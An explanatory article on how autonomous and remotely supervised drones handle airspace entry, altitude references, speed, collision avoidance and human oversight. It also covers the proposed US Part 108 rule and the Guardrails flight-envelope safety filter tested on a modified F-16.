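# Drones that decide without a human operator: airspace, speed, altitude and the use of force

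## What a drone has to decide in the air, and where a human can come in

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. People use drones to deliver parcels, inspect power lines, watch borders and, in war, to find and hit targets. In the simplest case, a person on the ground steers the drone by radio and keeps it in sight. On longer flights, beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), no person responsible for the drone can see it, and onboard software does much of the steering. A person sets a route or a destination, and the software controls the motors, follows the route and steers around hazards. Such a drone "decides" only in the sense that its software takes measurements, checks them against stored rules and limits, and selects one of several manoeuvres. In a crewed aircraft the pilot does this work, and many rules of the air are still written for aircraft with a pilot on board.

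Suppose a delivery drone is flying 400 feet (about 120 metres) above the ground at 30 metres per second, with the edge of an airport's airspace 600 metres ahead. Nobody is steering. The software has several separate things to settle:

- whether the drone may enter that airspace at all;
- whether, at its speed and height, it can still stop or turn away before the edge;
- whether another aircraft is in the way, or would be after a turn;
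- what to do if a motor, a sensor or the radio link fails;
- if the drone carries a weapon, whether to strike.

A drone's software has to determine whether the drone is legally allowed to enter an airspace and how much room it needs to stop or turn, and it can get one right and the other wrong. A drone may have permission to enter but still be on course to hit a helicopter. It may also be so close to airspace it isn't allowed to enter that a violent turn would be more dangerous than a short trespass. A strike also requires a judgement about what or who is on the ground, which can't be made from the drone's own position and speed.

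### Airspace volumes

Aviation authorities divide the sky into airspace volumes, each with a boundary on the map, a floor, a ceiling and rules of entry. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) draws the volumes, and its rules cover the whole sky. The FAA's *Airspace 101*, a guide for drone operators, distinguishes controlled airspace, where air traffic controllers direct and separate aircraft, from uncontrolled airspace, where they do not. A drone may generally fly in uncontrolled airspace below 400 feet above ground level (AGL), measured from the terrain directly below. Commercial operators need the FAA's permission to fly in controlled airspace.

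Controlled airspace is divided into lettered classes, and the FAA's *Section 2. Controlled Airspace*, part of its manual for pilots, describes their usual shapes. Class A starts at 18,000 feet above sea level, far above where small drones fly. Class B surrounds the busiest airports from the ground up to 10,000 feet, often in layers that widen with height. Class C, around mid-sized airports, has a core with a radius of 5 nautical miles that reaches from the ground to 4,000 feet above the airport. A shelf around the core extends to 10 nautical miles and has a floor no lower than 1,200 feet above the airport. Class D covers smaller airports with a control tower, up to 2,500 feet above the field. Uncontrolled Class G airspace lies underneath, from the ground up to 700 or 1,200 feet above it, according to Ohioline, an Ohio State University website.

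A pilot needs a controller's clearance to enter Class B, but only has to establish two-way radio contact before entering Class C. Either way, somebody has to be able to talk to a controller. Aircraft in both classes normally also need ADS-B Out, equipment that broadcasts the aircraft's position, altitude and velocity.

A map stored on the drone before take-off will not always show whether it may enter a given airspace. Some airspace is Class D only while the control tower is open and reverts to another class, possibly uncontrolled, when the tower closes. The FAA's *Section 4. Special Use Airspace* covers prohibited and restricted areas, which the agency creates by regulation. It also notes that the charts leave out temporary restricted areas, so a drone that relies on the chart alone could fly into one.

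### Four ways to state a height

Latitude and longitude have a common zero. Height has several, and the same drone at the same moment has a different height under each.

| Height measured from | Instrument or data needed | Typical use | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ground directly below (AGL) | Radio or laser altimeter, or a satellite position plus a terrain map | Height limits for drones | Old terrain maps; reflections off buildings |
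| Mean sea level | Corrected barometer, or a satellite position plus a sea-level model | Charts; floors and ceilings of airspace | Differences between national sea-level references |
| A level of air pressure | Barometer | Crewed aircraft | Weather |
| The ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical model of the Earth's shape | Satellite receiver | Drone navigation | No direct relation to ground or sea |

An airport 600 feet above sea level might have a Class C shelf whose floor is 1,200 feet above the field. Charts give such limits above sea level, so the chart prints the floor as 1,800 feet. Seven miles out, under the shelf, a drone crosses a hill whose top is 1,500 feet above sea level, flying at its limit of 400 feet above the ground. A program that compares 400 with 1,800 calculates 1,400 feet of clearance. Both numbers are correct, but the first is measured from the ground and the second from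 sea level. The drone is 1,900 feet above sea level, which puts it 100 feet inside the airspace it was supposed to pass under.

A barometer can serve as an altimeter because air pressure falls with height, but pressure also changes with the weather, so pilots have to keep resetting the instrument to the local value. *Flight Instruments*, a chapter of the FAA's handbook for pilots, describes a flight in Texas on which a pilot keeps an old setting that is 0.25 inches of mercury too high and ends up about 250 feet too low, which risks a collision with the ground. For a drone that has to stay below an altitude limit, the greater concern is flying higher than the altimeter shows. In another example from the chapter, an aircraft flies into higher pressure without a reset, and its altimeter shows 2,600 feet when it is really at 3,220.

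*The Vertical Challenge of Low-Altitude Economy* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that daily average pressure at Hong Kong's airport ranged from 986.1 to 1,035.7 hectopascals between 1997 and 2024. By the paper's rule of thumb of 8.3 metres per hectopascal, an altimeter set for one extreme would be wrong by about 410 metres at the other. A change of one standard deviation, 6.5 hectopascals, would cause an error of about 54 metres, nearly half of a small drone's permitted height.

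Small drones mostly avoid this by taking height from satellites. But SESAR JU, the European Union's partnership for air traffic research, points out that crewed aircraft rely on pressure and that the two systems are incompatible. Two aircraft in the same low airspace can therefore report heights that aren't directly comparable. SESAR JU's ICARUS project set out to give both groups a common reference. Yan and colleagues criticise ICARUS for putting pressure first to suit existing light aircraft, and want everyone to exchange heights above the ellipsoid instead. As an example of the current inconsistency, they cite two Chinese drone management systems, one of which uses the national sea-level reference and the other a height close to AGL.

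I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶

 a sensible proposal with a limited reach. A shared reference would prevent the mistake over the hill, where the program compared unlike numbers. It would not repair a bad measurement, since a barometric height converted to the ellipsoid keeps its barometric error, as the paper concedes. Nor would it do away with terrain maps while the law states drone limits above the ground. When Yan and colleagues compared recorded airport elevations with five open terrain datasets, the average differences were around 5 metres. Airports are flat and well surveyed, so a growing city is probably harder.

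### Speed, and the other inputs

A drone's speed is usually measured relative to the air or the ground. Airspeed is speed through the air, and it determines whether a wing produces enough lift. Groundspeed is speed over the ground, which is airspeed adjusted for wind, and it determines when the drone reaches a line on the map. A drone with an airspeed of 30 metres per second covers 600 metres in 20 seconds in still air. A tailwind of 10 metres per second cuts that to 15 seconds, and an equal headwind raises it to 30. The room needed to stop or turn also grows steeply with speed. A geofence, a boundary stored in software that the aircraft is meant not to cross, is therefore only useful if the software acts well before the aircraft reaches it.

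The decision also depends on how accurately the drone can measure its position. If the measurement may be wrong by 10 metres, the drone has to treat the boundary as 10 metres nearer. Wind and visibility also matter, as does battery charge, because a drone low on charge can't make a long detour or fly home. The software can request human help only while the radio connection to the operator works. If that connection fails, which is called a lost link, the software has to rely on what is on board.

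Other traffic is the hardest input to get right. ADS-B broadcasts are precise, but *Conflict Detection, Resolution, and Collision Avoidance for Decentralized UAV Autonomy* (2026), a review from the Austrian Institute of Technology, warns that they typically lack encryption and authentication, so an attacker can jam them or insert false aircraft. Some aircraft at low altitude broadcast nothing at all. A drone needs its own sensors to find those, and each type has weaknesses. Radar works in the dark and in most weather, but ground clutter can hide a target. Cameras capture fine detail but work poorly in glare and fog. Laser scanners measure distance well, but small ones have a short range. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Technologies that separate crewed and uncrewed aircraft* adds that radar tends to degrade gradually while visual systems can fail abruptly, which matters when nobody is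 watching. Designers therefore combine sensors. A detect-and-avoid system consists of these sensors and the logic that takes over a pilot's duty to see other aircraft and keep clear of them.

### Three layers of conflict management

Aviation prevents collisions in three layers, which act at different times, from well before a possible collision to the last few seconds.

In the planning stage, before take-off, operators or a traffic service compare intended routes and times, and move or delay a flight that would overlap with another. Once aircraft are in the air, separation means keeping them at least a set distance apart. In Class C airspace, for example, controllers can keep an aircraft flying by sight 500 feet above or below one flying on instruments. The Austrian review defines a conflict as a predicted loss of that minimum distance within a set time ahead, so there is normally still time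 for a controller on the ground or software on the aircraft to make a gentle correction.

Collision avoidance is the layer used when the safety margin is nearly gone. It involves abrupt manoeuvres over short times, and according to the review, the pilot or the automation on board is always responsible for it, independently of the ground. ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that includes a version for drones, belongs mainly to this layer. When there is no pilot on board, this layer needs software more than the others do, because a remote pilot depends on a link that may be slow or absent.

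How much of the middle layer should also move on board is debated. Central traffic management covers all the traffic and behaves predictably, and regulators can oversee it. The review acknowledges these advantages but argues that dense low-level traffic would strain the system, since every change of route requires messages and takes time. It recommends on-board separation as a complement to central control. Respondents to a British consultation took a similar view of the general principle. They asked for detect and avoid to count as one part of a multi-layer strategy, according to *Detect and Avoid Policy Concept* (2025), the UK Civil Aviation Authority's summary of responses.

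Layers only help if they do not all fail for the same reason. A wrong height reference can cause errors in both the plan and the separation check, because both compare reported heights. A radar on the drone avoids this error because it measures the other aircraft's position relative to the drone.

### Automation, autonomy and the place of the human

Automation means that a machine carries out a task in a way people have set in advance, as when an autopilot holds 400 feet. Autonomy means that the machine selects its own course of action, without asking a person, in a situation nobody has specified for it. A drone that meets an unexpected helicopter and chooses between turning and descending has some autonomy. The border between the two is blurred, and it makes more sense to classify each function of a machine than the machine as a whole.

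For any one function, a person can stand in one of three positions.

With a **human in the loop**, the drone acts only after a person approves the action. In flight, the software detects another aircraft, proposes a right turn and waits for the remote pilot to accept. On an armed drone, the camera picks out a vehicle, and the operator studies the picture before approving the shot.

With a **human on the loop**, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The drone makes the turn at once, and a supervisor who sees it on a screen can cancel it. A ship's defensive gun in automatic mode fires at incoming missiles while a sailor stands by to halt it.

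When the human is **out of the loop**, the machine acts and no person can intervene in time. For example, a drone that has lost its control link dodges a light aircraft, and its operator learns of it afterwards, if at all. Or a munition with no radio connection searches an area, matches a vehicle to a stored pattern and dives on it.

A supervisor with a stop button is on the loop only if there is time to use it. At a closing speed of 200 knots, two aircraft a kilometre apart meet in under ten seconds. In that time the supervisor has to notice the alert, understand it and send a command. Someone watching twenty drones may well not manage this, and is then out of the loop even if the operating manual provides for human supervision.

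Handing control back to a person has a similar weakness. Military & Aerospace Electronics describes designs that switch from automatic manoeuvres to alerts alone when confidence in the sensors falls below a threshold. This is cautious when an attentive pilot is at the controls, but if a drone has lost its link, the alert reaches nobody and the aircraft needs some other safe response.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, though governments still dispute the exact wording. Whether a drone meets this definition does not depend on who or what steers it. A drone can take off, cross a country, avoid other traffic and fly home with nobody at the controls, and still fall outside the definition if it fires only when an operator approves the target. A drone that a pilot steers by hand to a battlefield becomes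 an autonomous weapon system once the pilot switches on a mode in which it finds and attacks targets by itself.

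## Permission to enter: the US rule for drones flying out of sight

In the United States, the pilot of a small drone usually gets permission to enter controlled airspace from software within seconds, and then keeps the drone in sight. On 7 August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108 of the aviation regulations, which would make flight beyond visual line of sight routine. Software would do most of the flying while people supervise it.

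Under Part 107, the current rules for small drones, a company needs a waiver from the FAA to fly out of sight. Pilot Institute, a training company, gives the example of a pipeline operator who needs 20 waivers to keep inspections running. The FAA was still approving individual projects in November 2026, when it let Skyways fly an autonomous aircraft from Louisiana to a Shell platform in the Gulf, as RTTNews reported in *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026). The proposed Part 108 would replace most of these waivers with standing approvals. The FAA had not published a final version by 3 December 2026, and the final text may differ.

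### How the automated system handles a request

The existing software is the Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC). FAA-approved private companies run the apps, and the FAA supplies the data. The FAA divides the controlled airspace around each participating airport into a grid of cells, each a little over a mile from north to south. Air traffic staff set a maximum altitude for each cell in advance, between 0 and 400 feet above the ground, with lower limits near the runways.

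Suppose a surveyor wants to photograph a roof in a cell with an altitude cap of 200 feet. She asks to fly at 100 feet from two to three in the afternoon. The software compares 100 with 200, checks for temporary restrictions and returns an authorisation almost at once. No controller looks at the request, because the staff who set the cap have already accepted flights below it.

If she asks for 300 feet, the software can't approve the flight. It passes the request to the air traffic facility, where a person considers what else uses that airspace and approves or refuses. This can take days, so pilots may apply up to 90 days ahead. If she is in a hurry, she can ask again for 200 feet and get an answer in seconds. The cap is the height up to which flights can be approved without consulting controllers, and a flight at 300 feet may still be safe.

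LAANC authorises the pilot but does not control the drone. If the surveyor flies at 300 feet with permission for 100, or never applies, LAANC cannot stop her. For about a decade, the main thing that might have stopped her was a feature the manufacturer had added voluntarily.

### Whether the drone may refuse its operator

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for small drones, used to build no-fly zones into its aircraft. A DJI drone would not take off inside a restricted zone, such as the area around a large airport, and would stop at the edge if it approached from outside. An operator with a good reason to fly there had to ask DJI to unlock the zone.

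In January 2025 DJI stopped blocking flights in no-fly zones in the United States. It replaced its own maps with FAA data and turned the no-fly zones into warning zones, where the pilot sees an alert but can dismiss it and fly on. DJI argued that the operator should have the final say because regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and that the FAA had never required manufacturers to block flights. It also pointed to Remote ID, a signal by which a drone broadcasts its identity and position, as a newer way for the authorities to find offenders. The procedure for unlocking a zone had been a nuisance for emergency services, who sometimes needed to fly near an airport at short notice.

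One critic, Brendan Schulman, who had earlier run DJI's policy department, argued that automatic limits had done a good deal for aviation safety, especially with pilots who knew little about airspace. The announcement also came at a bad time for DJI, a few days after a small drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and damaged its wing. A built-in no-fly zone would have prevented that collision only if the drone had already received the temporary restriction around the fire.

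One side worries that a hard block could stop a police drone that has permission to search for a missing child beside a runway, and the other that a beginner could tap away a warning without reading it. Beginners far outnumber police drones, which favours the block. But permission depends on where the drone is, who is flying it and why, and a map stored on the aircraft contains only the location.

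That difficulty is likely to grow. In May 2026 the FAA proposed a way for critical infrastructure sites in 16 sectors to obtain restrictions on drones flying overhead. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, some operators, including those under Part 108, could still enter under specified conditions. Software that blocked every drone at such a boundary would therefore stop some that were allowed in. To avoid this, it would need a current record of each operator's permissions as well as a map.

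European law takes a middle course, called geo-awareness. Most drones sold for the EU's lower-risk flights, apart from the lightest, must be able to load official data on restricted zones and warn the pilot when a breach is likely. Manufacturers may add a function that blocks entry if it doesn't endanger the flight and the pilot can tell when it is acting. The United States requires neither warnings nor blocking for small drones, but DJI's drones there now voluntarily do roughly what European law requires.

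On a long automated flight, a warning may not reach anyone who can act on it. The software itself then has to keep the drone out of airspace it isn't allowed to enter. The Guardrails flight tests examined this kind of enforcement. Part 108 tends towards this arrangement because it would leave people with much less direct control than DJI's customers have.

### The limits in the proposal

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* gives a ceiling of 400 feet above ground level and a maximum weight of 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), including whatever the drone carries. According to NAAA, the association of American agricultural pilots, a drone in Class G airspace could fly up to 400 feet above the top of a structure if it stayed within 400 feet of the structure. A drone beside a 300-foot mast could therefore fly as high as 700 feet.

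Few drones could use the proposed rule's highest weight limit. Pillsbury's *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS*, a law firm's summary, lists weight tiers of 55, 110 and 1,320 pounds. Pilot Institute's breakdown puts ordinary parcel delivery in the lightest tier and crop spraying in the heaviest. Sprayers work over fields, where a falling aircraft is less likely to hit anyone.

Accounts of the speed limit differ. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* gives a maximum groundspeed of 87 knots (100 miles per hour), the same as in the existing rules for small drones. Pillsbury states that manufacturers would set the limits instead of the FAA. Both could be true if manufacturers set a limit for each model beneath a general maximum. At 87 knots, a drone 600 metres from an airspace boundary would reach it in a little over 13 seconds.

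Part 108 would also change what the FAA approves. A LAANC request covers a particular flight or a few hours at one place. Under Part 108, an operator would ask the FAA to approve an area, giving its boundaries, the places for take-off, landing and loading, and the approximate number of flights a day. The operator would have to show adequate radio coverage and have a procedure for a lost link. Before each flight, it would still have to check the route for restrictions and current notices.

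The requirements rise with the number of people below. Pilot Institute describes five categories. In Category 1, the drone stays more than a mile from any group of ten or more people. Category 3 begins within a mile of a group of 25, and the operator must use an approved method of coordinating its plans with those of other drones. Category 4, within half a mile of 100 people, also requires an operating certificate. The FAA reviews a company more thoroughly for a certificate than for a permit. Category 5 begins within half a mile of 2,500 people, and the drone must be able to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position.

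### Keeping drones apart from other traffic

Companies that the FAA calls automated data service providers would do much of the work of keeping aircraft separated. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, lists their services as strategic deconfliction, conformance monitoring and traffic management. An operator could hire a provider or become its own, and the FAA would approve and regulate the service either way.

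Strategic deconfliction is part of the planning layer. Each operator describes a flight as one or more blocks of airspace with a start and an end time. For example, if one delivery drone has reserved a block above a street from 10:00 to 10:05 and a second operator submits a route through the same block at 10:03, the service detects the overlap, and the second flight can wait two minutes or go around. Conformance monitoring then checks in real time whether each drone stays within its declared blocks. If a headwind delays the first drone and it is still over the street at 10:07, the plan no longer keeps the two apart, and someone has to be alerted.

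This protects drones only from other drones whose operators take part. General Aviation News (2025) quotes an analysis by the Experimental Aircraft Association, which represents private and amateur-built aviation, saying that the traffic services are not currently compatible with air traffic control's technology. The drones would not transmit ADS-B either. The FAA already keeps small drones off that system in most cases, because large numbers could crowd the frequency. A helicopter pilot with an ADS-B receiver would therefore see other helicopters on the display but no drones.

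Every Part 108 drone would have to detect and avoid "cooperative" crewed aircraft, those that broadcast their position. It could detect them with a radio receiver. Only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas would it also have to detect non-cooperative aircraft, which broadcast nothing. That takes radar, cameras, microphones or some other sensor, each of which has weaknesses. Turning the sensor's output into a manoeuvre is a separate problem, which Amazon's delivery drone has to solve in seconds.

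### What the people on the ground would do

Part 108 has no pilot in the usual sense. For operators that hold a certificate, the FAA describes two roles. An operations supervisor is responsible for overall safety, training and compliance. Flight coordinators oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary to keep a flight safe. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate. Pilot Institute adds that a coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience on the particular drone model, and could work at most 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week.

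The coordinator can intervene only in limited ways. DLA Piper (2025), summarising the public comments, explains that coordinators would give high-level commands through the automated system and would not fly the aircraft by hand. A command might be to land, hold position or return to base. Because the software works out how to carry out the command, the coordinator is on the loop.

Industry groups and many operators objected that this effectively rules out manual control. An experienced pilot might recover a drone in a situation its programmers had not foreseen, but under the proposal the pilot would have only the commands the manufacturer had provided. The counterargument is that manual control over a radio link is slow and can make things worse, particularly when the person taking over was not already steering. Which effect is larger depends on how often drones encounter situations their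 automation can't handle. The FAA would learn this partly from the reports operators must file once flights begin.

The summaries of the proposal give no single number of drones that one person may oversee. Under proposed section 108.720, as Pilot Institute describes it, the manufacturer's manual would state the ratio of aircraft to flight coordinators, and the FAA would review proposals to fly several drones at once case by case. Separate limits would apply to the size of a company's fleet. DRONELIFE and Pilot Institute agree that a delivery permit would cover up to 100 drones and a surveying permit up to 25, though they differ on some other uses. If a manual allowed 20 drones per coordinator, a company flying 100 would need five coordinators on duty.

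A manufacturer has a commercial reason to state a high ratio of drones to coordinators, because its customers save on wages. The FAA's review is the check on this, and a good review would consider bad days as well as ordinary ones. One coordinator may easily manage twenty drones when one has a weak battery, but a sudden storm can cause problems for all twenty at once. The coordinator could then attend to only one or two, and the rest would depend on their own software.

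### Who answers for a breach

Under Part 107 the remote pilot in command is directly responsible for the flight. Part 108 would move that responsibility to the operator, usually a company. Within the company, a supervisor would be "directly responsible for and the final authority" on safe and secure operation, according to the FAA's description, quoted by Pilot Institute. Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) lists safety, compliance and the adequacy of training among the supervisor's duties.

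A delivery drone might cross into restricted airspace because a data service sent it an old map, and the coordinator, watching fifteen other aircraft, might notice too late. The operator would answer to the FAA for the flight, because it has to know the restrictions along the route. It must also report malfunctions that lead a drone into an unauthorised area and failures of an automated data service. The service provider has its own obligations under a separate set of rules, Part 146. If the fault lay in the aircraft's software, the FAA could turn to the manufacturer, which must declare that its design meets accepted standards.

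The record-keeping duties would help investigators tell these cases apart. The operator has to record each flight's path and altitudes and the names of the people assigned to it. The service provider has to record its software revisions, and the manufacturer has to keep its test data. The FAA would have no pilot's certificate to suspend, so it would put pressure mainly on the company, through fines and the permit or certificate the company needs to fly. This suits an automated flight, because the company makes the decisions that matter most: which drone to buy, how many to give each coordinator and which data to trust. The danger is that the company blames a junior coordinator for an outcome no coordinator could have prevented.

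A person hurt by a falling drone would generally sue for compensation under state law, and the claim could be against the operator for negligence or the manufacturer for a defective product. Breaking a federal safety rule can count against the operator in such a case. If there was no pilot to blame, the main question would probably be whether the company was careless in relying on the software. American courts have little experience with that question in cases involving civilian drones.

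### Who gives way

Right of way determines which of two aircraft must change course. The current regulation, eCFR's *Operation near aircraft; right-of-way rules*, requires small drones to yield to all other aircraft. Part 108 would keep this rule in many places and reverse it in others. The exceptions appear in the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened the question for comment. In the table, a "silent" aircraft is one that does not broadcast its position by either ADS-B Out or an approved alternative device.

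| Crewed aircraft near a Part 108 drone | Who would yield | Must the drone be able to detect silent aircraft there? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting its position | Drone | Depends on the location |
| Silent, in Class B or C airspace | Drone | Yes |
| Silent, over a Category 5 area | Drone | Yes |
| Silent, taking off or landing at an airport or heliport elsewhere | Drone | No |
| Silent, anywhere else | Crewed aircraft | No |

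The last row is controversial. It follows from the equipment rules, because a drone can't yield to an aircraft it has no means of detecting. The FAA therefore proposed that the other aircraft should yield. The row above is awkward for the same reason. Near a small country airfield, the drone would have to give way to a silent aircraft it might be unable to detect. Presumably it would comply by staying out of the way altogether, since the FAA would also forbid drones to interfere with airport traffic.

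Part 108 would create "shielded areas" within 50 feet of power lines, railways, bridges and similar objects, on the assumption that crewed aircraft rarely fly there. NAAA's summary indicates that drones in these areas would not have to yield, even to aircraft that broadcast their position. Helicopter operators dispute that crewed aircraft rarely fly so close to structures. *Part 108*, by the helicopter industry association VAI, reports that a small sample of the association's members flew more than 40,000 hours a year within 400 feet of structures, including more than 25,000 hours within 50 feet.

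Private pilots made the broadest objection. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) had earlier sat on the committee that advised the FAA, and had dissented from the committee's report. In its comments on the proposal, AOPA (2025) repeated its two recommendations from that time, that drones should have some form of detect and avoid, on board or on the ground, and that right of way should continue to depend on how well an aircraft can manoeuvre. AOPA's Jim McClay called the change "a radical departure from traffic deconfliction norms" and objected that the FAA was making it because equipment would be difficult or expensive for drone companies. He accepted broadcasting as a useful layer of safety, but not as the only way to keep aircraft apart.

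The pilots' strongest argument is that drones are hard to see. A helicopter without ADS-B might be flying at 100 knots over farmland towards a drone that is one metre across and approaching at 30 metres per second. At a distance of 500 metres, the drone would look as large as a two-millimetre dot held a metre from the eye, and the two would meet about six seconds later. The drone carries lights and broadcasts Remote ID, but an ordinary cockpit has no display for Remote ID. Under the proposal, the helicopter pilot would be responsible for spotting the drone and turning away.

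Drone operators answer that their systems are built to avoid conflicts with other aircraft and that an ADS-B signal is usually the best way to do so, according to AVweb's *Part 108's Implications for Drone and GA Safety*. Other commenters told the FAA that sensors to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting would be prohibitively expensive and that nobody had adequately proved their safety value. Some thought the only workable solution was to require crewed aircraft to broadcast at low altitude. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet but decided against it because of the cost to aircraft owners.

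Each side is right about some weaknesses in the other's preferred equipment. A broadcast gives a precise position at long range, even in fog or darkness, but a hill can block the signal and the transmitter can fail or be switched off. Sensors on the drone don't depend on other aircraft's equipment, but they have a shorter range and raise false alarms. The proposal would require these sensors over the most densely populated areas and in Class B and C airspace, which weakens the argument that they are too costly or unproven. If they work well enough there, the remaining reasons to leave them out over farmland are their price and the rarity of aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Leaving them out may be reasonable over a remote pipeline, but it is harder to defend where crop dusters or rescue helicopters work every week.

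### The comments of January 2026, and the wait for a final rule

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments the FAA counted dealt with right of way in some form. On 28 January 2026 the agency reopened comments on the subject for 14 days and asked about alternatives to ADS-B Out, meaning small, possibly portable transmitters that a pilot could carry without rebuilding the aircraft. AVweb suggests that these might broadcast anonymously, which would address some pilots' worry that ADS-B lets strangers track them.

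The FAA asked basic questions, including whether devices that would satisfy the proposal were available, who made them, and how soon they could reach the American market if they weren't. It also asked about existing technical standards and any drawbacks of an indicator that would tell the pilot the device had stopped working.

That last question matters because, under the proposal, a failed beacon would change who has to yield. A pilot whose beacon failed over open country would lose the right of way without knowing it. She would expect the drone to turn, but a drone with no other sensor would not detect her and would fly on. Pilot Institute notes that the same reversal could affect aircraft that are legally allowed to fly without transmitting, such as some police flights. An indicator would help when a beacon fails, but a drone that could detect aircraft without a signal would cover both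 cases.

The reopening brought another wave of comments but no obvious compromise, as Ambrose describes in *Rulemaking Watch*. Commenters who wanted crewed aircraft to carry transmitters were asking the aircraft's owners to pay for integrating drones. Those who opposed any such requirement wanted the drone companies to pay, and the FAA complained that they had offered no solutions to the practical problems with its plan.

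The FAA had by then missed the first deadline for a final rule, 1 February 2026, which an executive order had set in June 2025. DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay to the dispute over right of way. The agency sent a final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026, according to Harrison (2026) in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, but the text was not public. The rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before the deadline set by Congress, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Until the FAA publishes it, pilots and drone companies can't know whether a helicopter that isn't broadcasting its position over open country will have to give way to a drone.

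## Staying out of forbidden airspace: the Guardrails flight tests

A drone must stop or turn before it reaches airspace it has no permission to enter, and how early it must begin depends mainly on its speed. DJI's old no-fly zones only had to hold back small drones that can brake to a hover. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, in which the pilot of a modified F-16 fighter deliberately flew toward the boundary. The software, Guardrails, is a safety filter that changes a pilot's or an AI's commands only when they would break a limit.

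### Stopping distance and turn radius

A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, can stop in the air. Suppose it takes half a second to react and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. From 28 metres per second, it travels 14 metres before it begins to brake and another 78 metres while braking (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration), or about 92 metres in all. From 14 metres per second, it stops in about 27 metres, because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter.

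A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, because its wings produce lift only while it moves. It has to turn away, and the radius of a level turn is

R = V² / (g tan φ)

where V is the airspeed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and φ is the bank angle, the tilt of the wings. At 30 metres per second and 45 degrees of bank, R is about 92 metres. An aircraft heading straight for a fence therefore comes 92 metres closer before it is flying parallel to it. If it approaches at 30 degrees to the fence instead, the same turn brings it only about 12 metres closer.

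| Speed | Quadrotor: distance to stop | Fixed-wing aircraft: turn radius at 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 14 m/s | 27 m | 20 m |
| 28 m/s | 92 m | 80 m |
| 30 m/s | 105 m | 92 m |
| 45 m/s (87 knots) | 223 m | 204 m |

The last row shows the speed limit given in some accounts of the proposed US rule. At 30 metres per second, a quadrotor 600 metres from an airport's airspace has about 16 seconds to start braking.

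A steeper bank tightens the turn but raises the load factor, which is the ratio of lift to the aircraft's weight and is felt by a pilot as g-force. A level turn requires 1.4 g at 45 degrees of bank and 3.9 g at 75. If the wind blows towards the fence at 10 metres per second, the aircraft drifts while it turns, and the 92 metres increase to about 145.

An altitude floor works in much the same way, except that the aircraft pulls up instead of turning. A jet flying at 200 metres per second and limited to 4 g loses about 5 metres while levelling off from a 5-degree descent, but about 180 metres from a 30-degree dive. Turns also widen with altitude, because the aircraft must fly faster in thinner air to get the same lift. At 20,000 feet, where the air is roughly half as dense as at sea level, a turn at the same bank angle is nearly twice as wide.

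### How the filter measures danger

Guardrails represents each limit by a safety function, h, which is positive on the permitted side, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it:

- for a floor, h is the aircraft's altitude minus the floor's;
- for a ceiling, h is the ceiling's altitude minus the aircraft's;
- for a fence, h is the distance to the fence at right angles, which the developers converted for the flights into the time left before the aircraft would reach it.

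When several limits apply, the software uses the smallest h. If a drone is 50 metres above its floor, 70 metres below its ceiling and 200 metres from a fence, h is 50. (The separate values have to be on comparable scales for this to make sense.)

An aircraft with a positive h can still be unsafe. A fixed-wing drone 10 metres from a fence and flying straight at it at 30 metres per second has a positive h but is certain to cross. The software therefore has to determine which states still allow the aircraft to avoid crossing, where a state includes variables such as position, altitude, heading and bank. Computing every such state is impractical for an aircraft because the work grows very rapidly with the number of variables, and the model behind Guardrails has eight.

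Guardrails therefore considers only one backup manoeuvre, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, to the left or the right, whichever is shorter. The software repeatedly simulates the aircraft starting this turn immediately. It records the smallest h along the simulated path and checks whether the aircraft would complete the turn within a set time. Together these give a second number, h_I, which can be thought of as the margin left if the aircraft began the turn now. The filter tries to keep the aircraft in the set of states where h_I is zero or more.

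This set leaves out some states that are safe. A pilot might be able to climb over a restricted area when there is no longer room to turn, but Guardrails does not count that as a way out. The error is on the cautious side, but the pilot loses some usable airspace.

### How the filter shares control

The filter mixes two commands, the pilot's k_d and the backup manoeuvre's k_b:

k = (1 − λ) k_d + λ k_b, with λ = exp(−β max(0, h_I))

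When λ is 0 the pilot has full control, and when it is 1 the backup manoeuvre does. The constant β sets how close to the limit the handover happens.

Suppose β is 0.02 per metre for the fixed-wing drone that needs 92 metres to turn. At 292 metres from the fence, its simulated turn leaves a margin of 200 metres, and λ is exp(−4), or about 0.02. At 112 metres, the margin is 20 metres, and λ is exp(−0.4), or about 0.67. Suppose also that the pilot commands a roll of 30 degrees per second towards the fence, while the backup manoeuvre is a roll of 20 degrees per second away from it. At 292 metres, the drone rolls towards the fence at 29 degrees per second. At 112 metres, it rolls away from the fence at about 3.5 degrees per second.

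Speed affects λ through the simulated turn. At 15 metres per second, the same drone needs 23 metres to turn, so at 112 metres from the fence it would have a margin of 89 metres and a λ of only 0.17.

Guardrails is based on the theory of control barrier functions. A safety function h is a control barrier function if, in every permitted state, the aircraft has some available command that keeps h from falling faster than a set limit, which tightens as h approaches zero. The usual filter built on this theory solves a small optimisation problem many times a second to find the acceptable command closest to the pilot's.

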